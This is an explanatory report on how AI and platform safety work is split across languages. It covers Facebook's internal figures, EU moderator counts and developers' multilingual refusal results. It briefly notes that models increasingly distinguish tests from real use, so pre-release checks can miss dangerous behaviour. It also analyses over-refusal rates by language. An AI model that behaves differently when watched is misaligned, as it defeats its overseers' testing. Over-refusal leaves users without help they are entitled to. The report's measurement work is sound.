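# Reporting how AI safety investment is distributed across languages and markets

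## What safety investment by language means and why people ask for it

Safety investment is the money, staff time and data that a company uses to keep its product from causing harm. A breakdown by language shows how much of it went to protecting people who use the product in Hindi, for example, and how much to protecting those who use it in English. AI developers sell the same chatbot to speakers of dozens of languages and rarely state how they divided the safety work among them. The question predates chatbots. Much of the argument, and the most quoted statistic, goes back to the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, took from Facebook in 2021.

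### How developers make a model safe

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to predict text by training on a large collection of web pages, books and code. English usually makes up the largest part of that collection. The model also learns from the harmful material in it, and right after this training it will continue instructions for a pipe bomb about as readily as a recipe.

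Developers start to change that with safety training. Staff or contractors write sample requests with good answers, or compare two of the model's answers and mark the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model towards the preferred answers. This is part of post-training, the work done on a model after its main training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements in models' capabilities also come increasingly from this phase. Each safety example is written in a particular language. A model that has learned to refuse a request in English will often refuse it in French too, because it treats the two versions as near equivalents. Refusals carry over less reliably to languages that make up little of the model's training data.

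The next step is red-teaming, in which people or other programs deliberately try to make the model misbehave so that the developer can find and fix its faults. A tester who speaks only English can find some faults by running attacks through translation software, but will miss the local slang for a drug and cannot tell whether an answer in Yoruba is dangerous or merely garbled.

Developers place filters around the model, which are separate programs, often smaller models called classifiers, that check a request before the model answers it or check the answer before the user sees it. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so a company with many English examples and no Amharic ones does not really know what its filter does in Amharic.

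After release, staff monitor use of the model by sampling conversations for signs of misuse, reading complaints and suspending accounts. Bengio and colleagues say this matters more than it used to because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so checks before release can miss dangerous behaviour. Monitoring requires a person or a reliable program that can read the language a complaint is written in.

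These layers are supposed to back each other up, but they are likely to fail together in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data, because the same shortage affects every layer. A widely spoken language can still be low-resource. Hausa, for example, has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa but far less text online than Swedish, which has about ten million speakers.

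A model can fail users in two ways. One is harmful compliance, as when someone asks in Hausa how to empty a neighbour's bank account and the model explains how. Its rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model helps with. The other is over-refusal, as when a mother asks in Bengali how to kill the lice in her daughter's hair and the model declines because the sentence contains the word "kill". Testers measure this as the share of harmless requests that the model declines. A developer can reduce either rate to zero by letting the other rise sharply, so refusal quality has to include both.

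### Effort and results, languages and markets

An input measure counts what the developer put into safety work in a language, such as hours of red-teaming in Korean, Korean safety examples, or Korean speakers on the staff. An outcome measure records how the model behaves for users, such as how often it complies with harmful requests in Korean. The two measures can disagree. Testers can spend a month on Thai and find little because they are working from a poor script, while a model may behave well in a language close to a well-served one with hardly any work on that language.

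Some published figures don't measure outcomes, although they appear to. Facebook reported that it removed 97 percent of the hate speech it found. In the evidence session recorded in UK Parliament's *Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), Haugen explained that the company had divided the amount its automated systems caught by that same amount plus whatever users had reported and staff had taken down. The calculation left out posts that nobody caught. She put the share of all hate speech that Facebook removed at 3 to 5 percent.

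People also easily confuse a language with a market, meaning a country or region where a company does business. Spanish is spoken in many markets, including Mexico, Spain, Argentina and much of the United States. According to Democracy Journal, 22 percent of American families, roughly 66 million people, speak a language other than English at home, so a company's figure for the United States can't be treated as its figure for English.

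India shows the confusion from the other side, because it is one market with many languages. Facebook sorted the world's countries into tiers for elections, and Platformer's *The tier list* places India in the top one, "tier zero", alongside only Brazil and the United States. Countries in that tier got war rooms and continuous monitoring. Yet according to an internal case study that the Indian news site The Wire found in Haugen's legal complaints, much anti-Muslim content went unflagged because Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers. The study has no date, and Facebook has since stated that its systems cover both languages. Still, a report by market would have put India near the top while classifiers for two of its largest languages were missing.

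Even a single language may be too broad a category for reporting safety investment. Haugen told the UK Parliament committee that she would not be surprised if systems built mainly for American English worked less well in Britain.

### The Facebook disclosures

Haugen joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2019 and worked on civic misinformation and then on counter-espionage. After leaving in 2021, she gave thousands of pages of internal documents to Congress and to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. News organisations in the United States and Europe then reported on the documents.

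The best-known figure in those documents is the geographic split of resources for work against misinformation. The Wire reports, from the complaints that Haugen's lawyers filed with the Commission, that 87 percent went to the United States and 13 percent to the rest of the world. The United States and Canada together had only 10 percent of the company's daily users. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower’s power* (2021), which carries a Washington Post investigation, cites a 2020 summary with a slightly different split of 84 percent for the United States and 16 percent for a "Rest of World" that included India, France and Italy.

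The 87 percent appears to be a share of working time. Business Insider's *Facebook spent the equivalent of 319 years* (2021), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Facebook spent 2.8 million hours in 2020 on false or misleading content in the United States. If those hours are the 87 percent, the worldwide total was about 3.2 million hours, which leaves about 420,000 for all other countries. At 2,000 hours a year per job, that is roughly 1,400 full-time jobs for the United States and 210 for the rest of the world. Per daily user, the United States got at least 60 times as much of this work as the rest of the world, or at least 47 times using the Post's figures.

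Facebook stepped up its policing of misinformation in the United States during the 2020 election year, so the gap may have been smaller in other years. But the 2020 gap was so large that even a much smaller one would be substantial.

Most people know the figure in another form. At the U.S. Senate hearing of 5 October 2021, Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether Facebook puts a money value on its users. Speaking from memory, Haugen said of English's share, "I believe it's like 87 percent of all the misinformation spending", and said that only about 9 percent of users speak the language. Others repeated the figure without her "I believe". Two weeks later, for example, *To mitigate disinformation, think global and act local* (Creevy, 2021) presented it as a revelation that 87 percent of Facebook's investment against misinformation was in English-language content.

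That version treats a country as a language and, if the unit was indeed hours, working time as money. The 9 percent cannot be right either if Haugen's own lawyers are correct. In their complaint, quoted by Just Security, they say nearly two-thirds of 2.8 billion users speak a language other than English, which leaves more than a third for English. The 9 percent is probably the North American share of daily users, cited by mistake. More accurately, some 84 to 87 percent of Facebook's work against misinformation in 2020, most likely counted in hours, concerned the United States. That figure does not cover hate speech, child safety or anything else the company would call safety.

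Haugen told the Senate committee that she held documents on operational investment by language, and that they revealed "a consistent pattern of under-investment" outside English. She gave no number, so the claim about languages rests on her description of those documents and on particular cases. She testified that Facebook's safety systems supported two languages in Ethiopia. She said the country had six languages, but it has more than 70. In London, she testified that the company's system had also made the opposite error, labelling 76 percent of counter-terrorism posts as terrorism in what she believed was an Arabic dialect. This error resembles over-refusal by AI models, and it silenced the people who were arguing against violence.

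Facebook's spokeswoman, Dani Lever, answered that the company had made progress and had native speakers reviewing content in over 70 languages. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Haugen's complaint, because a language counts even if it has only one reviewer. She had objected to an earlier claim of 50 supported languages, saying that most of them got a tiny fraction of the protection that English had.

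In written answers to the senators, she proposed instead that Facebook publish a list of its labelling systems, the languages and dialects each one covers, and the precision and recall of each system in each language. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. Poor recall corresponds roughly to harmful compliance in a chatbot, and poor precision to over-refusal.

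She expected the company to object that "bad guys" could use such a list to find the holes. Her reply was that they already know where the holes are, because they test the platform continuously, and that only legislators and the public don't know. This reply is, if anything, stronger for chatbots, since anyone with a free translation tool can try a forbidden question in twenty languages in an afternoon. It is weaker for holes that take skill to find, which a developer would have reason to fix before publishing them.

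The comparison with Facebook is limited because some of a language model's safety training carries over to other languages. A classifier trained only on English posts may be of little use on Bengali ones, so if Facebook did no work in Bengali, its Bengali users had almost no protection. A small Bengali share of an AI developer's hours is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than it would have been at Facebook, but the developer still needs outcome figures in Bengali to show that the training carried over.

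### Who would use the figures

Users have the most at stake and the least information. Haugen told the senators that many people are led to believe Facebook's safety systems cover their language, when they are using a "raw original dangerous version" of the product. Few people will read a table of refusal rates, but a clinic, school or consumer group might use one to decide whether to recommend a chatbot for questions about medicines in Tagalog or to tell people to ask in English if they can.

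A regulator would use the report to decide what to ask for next. Haugen gave the example of self-harm content. She had heard from a government source that Facebook said it did not track such content. If Facebook had to list its systems, officials could see that it had none for self-harm and demand a classifier. Similarly, an authority in Nairobi that saw no red-teaming hours for Swahili could ask for a test before the next release. EU law already requires some of this information from social media platforms, which must count their moderators by language.

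Business customers want figures by language to help them decide what to buy. A bank that wants an assistant for its customers in Indonesian must choose a model, decide whether to add its own filter and settle which languages to launch first. It will care about over-refusal at least as much as about harm, because an assistant that declines ordinary questions about loans is useless. Facebook's advertisers faced a similar decision after the riots of 2020 and again after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, when they asked the company's sales staff whether they should come back. Haugen testified that the staff had talking points to the effect that Facebook was doing everything in its power and took down all the hate speech it found. Figures by language would have helped the advertisers check those claims.

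Investors want to know how much a safety failure would cost a company. Haugen's lawyers took her complaints to a financial regulator. According to Just Security, one complaint argued that Facebook knew its handling of such problems could affect its advertising revenue and valuation. A fund manager could compare a developer's safety figures with its growth plans. If the plans depend on India and Indonesia but nearly all the safety work is in English, the fund has reason to question the management or pay less for the shares.

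Revenue also helps explain how a company arrives at such a split without anyone intending it. Klobuchar cited advertising revenue of $51.58 per user in the United States and Canada in one quarter. In Haugen's view, Facebook invested more in the users who brought in more revenue, although danger was not distributed in the same way.

The developer would use the figures to decide where to hire and which language to test next. It may also have a commercial reason to want them. Facebook left a group of users without its protections to measure the difference, and Haugen testified that these users spent less time on the site. But companies don't always want to find more problems. Haugen's last team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about, and she said such understaffing discouraged people from building better detectors because they would only find more cases. If companies had to publish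 a result for each language, they would have to run the tests even where nobody yet had time to deal with the findings.

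## What social media platforms' moderator counts show

Haugen's documents gave one split, for one company in one year. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires the largest social media platforms to publish figures by language twice a year. Most of these figures count content moderators, the people who review posts and decide whether to take them down. The figures are probably the closest thing to a report on safety investment by language, and researchers have had three years to test how useful they are.

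### What Article 42 requires

The Act places its heaviest duties on very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Art. 42 DSA*, a copy of the text from the law firm Hannes Snellman, sets out what these platforms must report at least every six months. For each of the EU's 24 official languages, a platform must give the number of people it dedicates to moderation and indicators of how accurate its automated moderation is. It must also describe the moderators' qualifications, linguistic expertise and training. User numbers, however, are reported by country, so a reader can learn how many people in Austria use a platform but not how many people use it in German.

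The article lets platforms withhold sensitive passages from the risk assessments and outside audits they must also publish, but it has no such exemption for moderator counts and accuracy figures. EU lawmakers apparently did not worry that a list of weak languages would help "bad guys", a concern Haugen had expected from Facebook.

For the first two years, each platform chose its own layout. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) then imposed a common template of machine-readable tables for data from 1 July 2025. The first reports in this format were due at the end of February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Most platforms have since published a second round, listed under August 2026 in the Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

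Under the template's rules, a moderator counts towards a language if she understands it at level B2, the fourth of six levels on the usual European scale of language ability. The total is in full-time equivalents, so two half-time moderators count as one. Someone who knows German, French and English counts once for each language but only once in the total, so the language rows can add up to far more than the total. A platform must enter a zero for any language it has no moderators for, and may leave a row blank only if the row doesn't apply. It must also explain in words how it arrived at its count.

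The platform reports the accuracy, precision and recall of each of its automated moderation systems, broken down by language. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is usually the least useful of the three because few posts break the rules. If three posts in 1,000 do, a filter that never flags anything is right 99.7 percent of the time but has a recall of zero. The platform counts a mixed-language post under the language that contains the offence. A German video with English subtitles counts as German if the offence is in the speech and as English if it is in the subtitles. An offence that is only in the pictures does not count towards any language.

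### What the platforms have published

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first harmonised reports of eight platforms against these instructions. Half failed to break down their accuracy figures by language. The table gives each platform's breakdown and its self-reported overall precision and recall.

| Platform | Breakdown of accuracy figures | Precision | Recall |
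|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 98% | 87% |
| X | 7 languages | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Snapchat | by country | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | by country | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (users' content) | by country | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | none | 96% | 93% |

LinkedIn's entry is less certain than the others, because Trujillo and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper that it reported by country. Facebook put its accuracy at 100 percent while its recall was 52 percent, as one would expect when violations are rare. YouTube probably calculated recall differently from the other platforms, because its figure, taken literally, would mean that its filters miss almost every forbidden video. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of content and had used countries as a stand-in.

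The moderator counts also have problems. X listed more English-speaking moderators than it had moderators in total. Meta declared all of its moderators proficient in English, though only 4 percent of them work exclusively in it. YouTube put 6,024 people in a "language-agnostic" category without explaining the term. INACH, a network of organisations against online hate, has reproduced figures from an earlier YouTube report in which that category covers people who review material without language, such as images. At the time of that report, YouTube had 4,187 moderators for English, 53 for Dutch, 22 for Bulgarian and 10 for Estonian. Some of these faults are easy to fix, and the template lets platforms publish corrected versions as long as they keep the old ones online. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026), for example, reached version 2.0 within five weeks.

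X's *DSA Transparency Report* for an April-to-September period before the template shows how much moderator figures depend on the way a company counts. X sorted its 1,275 moderators by primary language: 1,117 for English, 69 for German, 67 for French, 15 for Spanish, five for Portuguese and one each for Italian and Bulgarian. A separate table of secondary languages, which overlaps with the first, lists 41 people for Spanish, 22 for Portuguese and one for each of five more languages, including Polish and Greek. Twelve official EU languages appear in neither table. One of them is Dutch, for which X had one of its 2,294 moderators in 2023, according to Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). Another table in X's report sorts the moderators by years in the job, and its rows add up to 1,329 rather than 1,275.

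Even figures of this quality have been useful to a regulator. According to EUbusiness, the European Commission demanded internal documents from X after a report showed that X had almost 20 percent fewer moderators than in October 2023 and covered seven EU languages, down from 11. Comparing a company with its own past avoids many, but not all, of the differences in method between companies. In the report with 1,275 moderators, X covers seven EU languages if only primary languages are counted, and 12 if secondary languages are included.

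### Moderators relative to content

Whether 15 moderators are enough for Spanish depends on how much Spanish content there is to moderate. Manuel Tonneau of the University of Oxford and colleagues addressed this problem in *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*. They collected the counts that YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn published between summer 2023 and autumn 2024, and averaged them for each platform. If a report omitted an EU language, they assumed it had no moderators.

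They then needed to know how much content each language has. No platform has to report this, so they estimated it for two of the six. For X they used all 375 million public tweets from a single day in September 2022, and for YouTube a random sample of about 26,000 videos. They identified languages with fastText, a program that predicts a text's language and gives each prediction a score. Because these scores can be misleading, they compared them with native speakers' judgements and converted them into probabilities by isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. They redrew their samples 1,000 times to see how much chance could have shifted the results.

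The last step was to divide moderators by content and compare the result with English. This gives an allocation ratio, which for Portuguese is:

(Portuguese moderators ÷ Portuguese content) ÷ (English moderators ÷ English content)

X's first report, in 2023, listed 41 Portuguese-speaking moderators and 2,294 English-speaking ones. On the day of the tweet collection, 5.4 percent of original tweets were in Portuguese and 27.6 percent in English, according to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). That works out to 7.6 moderators per percentage point of tweets for Portuguese and 83 for English, a ratio of about 0.09, or 9 percent. A ratio of 1 would mean that Portuguese had as many moderators for its volume of content as English. The published ratio, which averages several reports, is also 9 percent. The Media Leader gives it along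 with 7 percent for both Arabic and Spanish.

YouTube had more moderators relative to content for most EU languages than for English, though Spanish and Portuguese were notable exceptions. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic averaged 55 percent of English's allocation on YouTube, compared with 7.5 percent on X.

On X, only German and Bulgarian had more moderators relative to content than English. Bulgarian had very few moderators, but it ranked high because its volume of tweets was so small. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian for 78 times as much content. Bulgarian is still not well protected on X, because so few people can't cover nights and holidays. The ratio for a small language therefore means little without the headcount.

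The study also estimated that about 16 million people in the EU use X in a country whose language has no moderator on the platform. The equivalent figures were 8 million for LinkedIn and 7 million for Snapchat, while YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for nearly all the official languages. The figure for X includes all its users in those countries, many of whom post in another language. According to a summary of *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, the languages without moderators on X made up on average 31 percent of tweets in the countries where they are official.

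The ratios compare tweets from 2022 with moderator counts from 2023 and 2024, though the mix of languages on X probably didn't change enough in that time to matter much. The choice of headcount matters more. Portuguese gets about 2 percent of English's allocation if one uses the primary languages in X's later report, and about 9 percent if one uses the secondary table instead and assumes that all 1,275 moderators know English. Portuguese does badly either way, but the choice of table changes the ratio fourfold. At Meta, where every moderator counts as an English speaker, the choice could determine the result.

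Most Spanish and Portuguese posts come from Latin America, but Article 42 covers only staff for the service in the EU. X's moderators work on posts from anywhere, so it is fair to compare their numbers with tweets from anywhere. If YouTube left out Spanish moderators who work only on Latin American videos, its 55 percent figure is too low.

### From headcount to protection

An allocation ratio compares a language with English but doesn't show whether English itself has enough moderators. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues tried to find out by estimating how much hate speech X's moderators could stop. They took 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, sampled from eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. Three native speakers judged each tweet by the platform's own rules. On average, 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful, and about 80 percent of those were still online five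 months later.

They found that no classifier could be left to delete hate speech by itself, because it would either miss much of it or remove a lot of harmless posts. But the classifiers were good at ranking. About half of all hateful tweets were in the 3.2 percent with the highest scores, so a moderator who starts at the top of the list will find hate speech much faster than one who reads at random. The researchers simulated a system of this kind, in which the number of tweets that people can review in a day is:

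moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per tweet

They assumed that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that every tweet needs three reviewers, which comes to about 267 tweets a day per moderator. They also assumed that 31 percent of moderators deal with hate speech, because hate speech made up that share of X's manual decisions in 2024. That leaves 25 of X's 81 German-speaking moderators, who can review about 6,700 tweets a day, or roughly half a percent of all German tweets. X's first report listed 12 Arabic-speaking moderators, as the Daily Dot noted. Under the same assumptions, they can review about one in 12,000 Arabic tweets.

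The simulation estimated coverage and prevented exposure for each language. Coverage, the share of hateful tweets that reach a human reviewer, ranged from about 1 percent in Spanish to 25 percent in German. Prevented exposure is the share of likes, replies and reposts on hateful tweets that would have been avoided by removing the tweets promptly. To estimate prevented exposure, the simulation had moderators prioritize tweets that were already getting attention. They prevented 24.5 percent of exposure on average across the six languages for which X had reported staff. Nearly all of that was in English, French and German, and the figures for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were close to zero.

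About 1,000 moderators working on hate speech were enough for a high level of prevention in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many. Arabic had about nine times as many tweets, which may account for most of the difference. The rest would come from weaker detection, which an allocation ratio can't measure. The cost was not prohibitive. The researchers estimated that preventing 80 percent of exposure would cost about $21 million a year for German, and 7.9 percent of the company's revenue for all eight languages together.

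These figures estimate what moderators could do under simple assumptions. The simulation generously assumes that moderators act soon after a tweet appears and never misjudge one. But it also assigns three reviewers to each tweet, which is more than platforms normally use, and with one reviewer the same staff could read three times as many tweets. The 31 percent figure covers the whole company, and nobody outside X knows whether it holds for Arabic.

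What happened to the real tweets casts more doubt on headcounts. In the simulation, German was far better protected than Spanish, but the researchers found no clear difference between languages in how often hateful tweets had actually disappeared. Hateful tweets are rare, so the researchers could have detected only large differences. Still, hateful tweets disappeared only slightly more often than other tweets. Employing German speakers evidently did not mean that they spent their time removing German hate speech.

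### What a headcount leaves out

The most basic omission is the time each moderator spends on each language. The template asks for full-time equivalents in the total, but a moderator who spends 38 hours a week on English and two on French still adds one to the French row. A company could use this to inflate its counts deliberately, but the figures would be misleading even if it followed the rules in good faith.

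The moderator counts also don't show workload. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of the EU's database of moderation decisions, found no obligation in the Act to report the language of the content that a platform moderated. Readers therefore can't calculate cases per moderator in each language, and YouTube's 22 Bulgarian moderators could be idle or swamped. The published user numbers are a poor substitute for case counts. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube had reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

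Totals also combine moderators who work on the EU with those who work on other regions. According to Social Media Today, Meta's figure of about 15,000 content reviewers covered its worldwide operation, and the 1,849 moderators that X listed at the time also weren't assigned only to EU matters. Comparing such totals with a platform's number of EU users makes the platform look better staffed than it is.

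A platform's claim to cover every country can hide gaps in the languages it covers. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 but none for Maltese or Irish, as Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews. The company claimed to cover at least one official language of every member state, which it could do because English is an official language in both Malta and Ireland.

A language row also doesn't show how well the moderators understand what people write. A moderator with B2 proficiency can follow a news article but may miss sarcasm or a new slur. Dialects make this harder. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) covers Tamil, Swahili, Quechua and Maghrebi Arabic (the Arabic of North Africa), drawing on interviews with 22 AI specialists in those languages. Moderation errors are typically high in all four. A row for "Arabic" would not show whether any of the moderators could read a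 post from Morocco.

A platform with no moderators who speak a language can have others read translations, but they may judge posts differently than native speakers would. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* describes a survey in which people judged posts in the original Mandarin or in English translation. English-speaking reviewers judged the harmfulness of the translated posts differently from native speakers.

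Automation makes a change in headcount hard to interpret. According to Drecksler (2026), who writes an e-commerce newsletter, Meta cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 in March 2026 to roughly 5,900 in August, in line with its plan to give more of the work to AI. If the AI systems work well in Slovak, Slovak users may have lost nothing. Checking this would require recall figures for Slovak from before and after the cut.

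The largest omission is every language that isn't official in the EU. There is no row for Hindi, Bengali or Amharic, so the law would not have exposed the gaps in India and Ethiopia that Haugen described. X's first report did include 12 Arabic speakers and two Hebrew speakers, but it had no counts for Indonesian or Turkish, so Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had to leave both languages out of their estimates under current staffing.

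### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer could adopt much of the template as it stands. A fixed list of languages stops a company from reporting only its best ones, and the rule about zeros requires it to disclose the languages for which it has no staff. A minimum level of proficiency would suit red-teamers and people who write safety examples, although the developer should count the hours they worked in each language rather than the languages they know. Precision and recall apply to the filters around a chatbot, which do the same job as a platform's classifiers. The developer could also count the staff who read flagged conversations and complaints after release, as platforms count moderators.

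Only the developer can report how much a chatbot is used in each language. Researchers could estimate this for X because tweets are public, but chatbot conversations are private. Snapchat's excuse is weaker for chatbot developers, since most of what people send a chatbot is text and a program can usually recognise the language. Such programs make more mistakes with low-resource languages and with messages that mix two languages.

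Dividing safety work by use makes less sense for a model than for a platform. Twice as many posts need roughly twice as many moderators, but a developer trains a model once, however many people use it. A language with ten times the users does not need ten times the red-teaming, and one with few users may still need a lot. Some safety training also carries over from English, so a model trained without Estonian safety examples may still refuse a dangerous request in Estonian.

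Testers can check fairly easily whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues needed 36 annotators to find hateful tweets, which turned up at a rate of about one in 350, and then had to wait five months to see which ones disappeared. Someone testing a chatbot can write the harmful requests and have the answers the same day, so an AI developer has much less reason than a platform to publish only headcounts.

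## What AI developers disclose by language now

AI developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, also called model cards. They release a card with a new model to describe what the model can do, what risks it poses and how they tested it. Apart from a few legal duties, each developer decides what to include, much as platforms chose their own layouts before the EU imposed a template.

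Yong and colleagues surveyed these documents in 2025. Of 24 leading models with a system report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but developers reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming for only five. The reports for at least 15 of the 20 therefore don't show whether both kinds of safety work went beyond English. Some of those developers may have done the work without mentioning it. The count also doesn't measure the amount of work, so a developer that tried a few prompts in Spanish could count the same as one with testers in thirty countries.

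The clearest change since then is in outcome measures. Anthropic's cover both whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones.

### Anthropic's results in seven languages

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company offered the model only to selected partners for defending software against attack, but still ran its usual safety tests. Testers gave the model single requests, some harmful and some harmless, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model responded harmlessly to 97.84 percent of the harmful requests and declined 0.06 percent of the harmless ones.

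The same pages contain results for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier, publicly available model. The table gives both models' harmful compliance rates, converted from Anthropic's harmless response rates.

| Language | Mythos Preview: harmful compliance | Mythos Preview: over-refusal | Opus 4.6: harmful compliance | Opus 4.6: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.36% | 0.03% | 1.63% | 0.39% |
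| Arabic | 2.10% | 0.05% | 0.29% | 1.09% |
| Chinese | 2.47% | 0.08% | 0.64% | 0.57% |
| French | 2.22% | 0.04% | 0.84% | 0.61% |
| Korean | 1.99% | 0.08% | 0.49% | 0.81% |
| Russian | 2.03% | 0.05% | 0.80% | 0.40% |
| Hindi | 1.94% | 0.06% | 0.41% | 1.11% |
| All seven | 2.16% | 0.06% | 0.73% | 0.71% |

Anthropic describes the differences between languages for Mythos Preview as minimal, and the figures support this. Its language tables omit margins of error, but readers can estimate them from the pooled results. The pooled harmful compliance rate has a margin of 0.12 percentage points, which implies roughly 56,000 answers, or 8,000 per language, if it is the usual 95 percent margin and the answers are independent. Each language's rate then has a margin of about 0.3 points, and the half-point gap between Chinese and Hindi is about what chance would produce. Over-refusals are so rare that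 the English rate of 0.03 percent would be two or three refusals in 8,000 answers, and the Korean rate of 0.08 percent would be about six.

The differences between languages for Opus 4.6 are too large to be due to chance. It helped with harmful requests four times as often in English as in Hindi, and declined harmless ones nearly three times as often in Hindi as in English. Arabic, Hindi and Korean had the three lowest rates of harmful compliance and the three highest rates of over-refusal. Together, the two measures suggest that the model was more likely to refuse any request in Hindi, harmful or not. The harmful compliance rates alone would make it look as if Hindi speakers had the better product. A grader that overlooked harmful details in Hindi could explain the low harmful compliance, but not the extra refusals of harmless requests.

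None of this is alarming, since even the worst over-refusal rate is about one request in 90. But results varied more across languages for the model that the public could use than for the one it couldn't.

The choice of languages is a bigger limitation. Korean, the smallest of the seven, has around 80 million speakers, and the others have hundreds of millions. None is clearly a low-resource language, although Hindi has much less text online than its number of speakers would suggest. The results therefore can't show how the model behaves in Hausa or Amharic, where safety training is least likely to carry over from English. The list also leaves out some very large languages, including Spanish, Portuguese and Bengali.

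### Where the breakdown stops

The tests that Anthropic split by language were also among its easier ones. Anthropic ran a harder set of single requests, with 1,000 prompts per category, only in English.

Long conversations are harder still. In these tests another model plays a user who steers gradually towards something harmful, and Anthropic counts the conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.6 gave a harmless answer to 99.4 percent of single requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 64 percent of the long conversations. The figure for Mythos Preview was 94 percent. Anthropic did not split these results by language, and its samples were probably too small to do so. The margins of error, 7 and 14 points, suggest well under a hundred conversations per model, which would leave a dozen or fewer for each of seven languages.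 A developer that wanted figures by language for its hardest tests would have to run many more conversations.

Anthropic also did not combine the breakdown by language with the one by topic. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 almost entirely because of requests about illegal drugs, which it handled badly more than 25 percent of the time. Local slang matters in this topic, so it would be useful to know whether the failures were worse in some languages, but the totals are not enough to tell. For example, if drugs made up a sixteenth of the requests, the model could have failed on 21 percent of drug requests in one language and 29 percent in another while the totals for the two languages differed by only half a point.

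Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, covered the same seven languages and 16 policy areas but gave only pooled rates for these tests. Harmful compliance was 3.66 percent and over-refusal 0.09 percent. The company had evidently recorded the language of each request, so a breakdown would have required little more than an extra table.

A pooled rate can conceal a much worse result in one language. In April, Anthropic's pooled figures were plain averages of the seven languages. If the July figure is also a plain average, and six of the languages had a harmful compliance rate of 3 percent, the seventh would have a rate of 7.6 percent. Nothing suggests that Opus 5 has such an outlier, and the April results make a large one less likely. But the pooled figure is equally consistent with seven similar rates and with one that is more than twice as high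 as the rest. A plain average also gives Korean the same weight as English, however many people use each, so it doesn't describe a typical user's experience.

The July card adds a distinction that the April one lacked. Anthropic tested Opus 5 both on its own, as a business would get it, and in the Claude.ai app, where a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) tells it more about how to handle risky topics. In the app, harmful compliance fell from 3.66 to 1.46 percent, while over-refusal rose from 0.09 to 0.47 percent. These are large relative changes from about a page of text. Pooled rates can't show whether the instructions work as well in a Korean conversation as in an English one.

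Both configurations exclude the filters that Anthropic runs around the model, some of which it tests separately. For the classifiers meant to stop cyberattacks, Anthropic reports recall by model, with several kinds of harmful activity combined. The results show that Opus 5's filters catch nearly as much as those of Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, but not whether they catch as much in Arabic as in English.

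### Google and OpenAI

Google publishes a multilingual safety figure that is harder to use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, has one row for an automated safety test "across multiple languages". The score changed by −0.48 percentage points (lower is better) from the previous model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. The card doesn't name the languages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February, has a similar row.

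A change is hard to interpret without the starting level. A fall of 0.48 points would nearly halve a failure rate of 1 percent but hardly affect one of 20 percent. Readers can't work out the level by adding up the changes from card to card, because Google DeepMind warns that it has improved its tests and results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

Other rows show that, over the same interval, the main text safety test got worse by 1.17 points and unjustified refusals rose by 0.84 points. Google's staff reviewed the losses by hand and found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. The rise in unjustified refusals is also pooled across languages. If it came mostly from a few languages, their speakers would have noticed a much larger change than 0.84 points, and the multilingual safety score might have improved because the model was refusing more in those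 languages. The published figures are as consistent with that explanation as with a real improvement.

Google DeepMind published a separate report for the larger Gemini 4 Argon model in October, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Its chapter on safeguards has a part called "Coverage Evaluations", divided into cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. "Coverage" in such documents usually refers to kinds of harm, so a reader interested in language coverage should check which sense the developer means.

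OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of test conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use, which the company chose because its existing models weren't yet handling them well. These conversations reflect what people actually ask better than requests invented by staff, but someone has to notice a failure before it can become a test case. If OpenAI's monitoring is better in English than in Amharic, failures in Amharic will be less likely to enter the set, and the model will look better than it is. A count of the test conversations in each language would let readers judge how serious this problem is.

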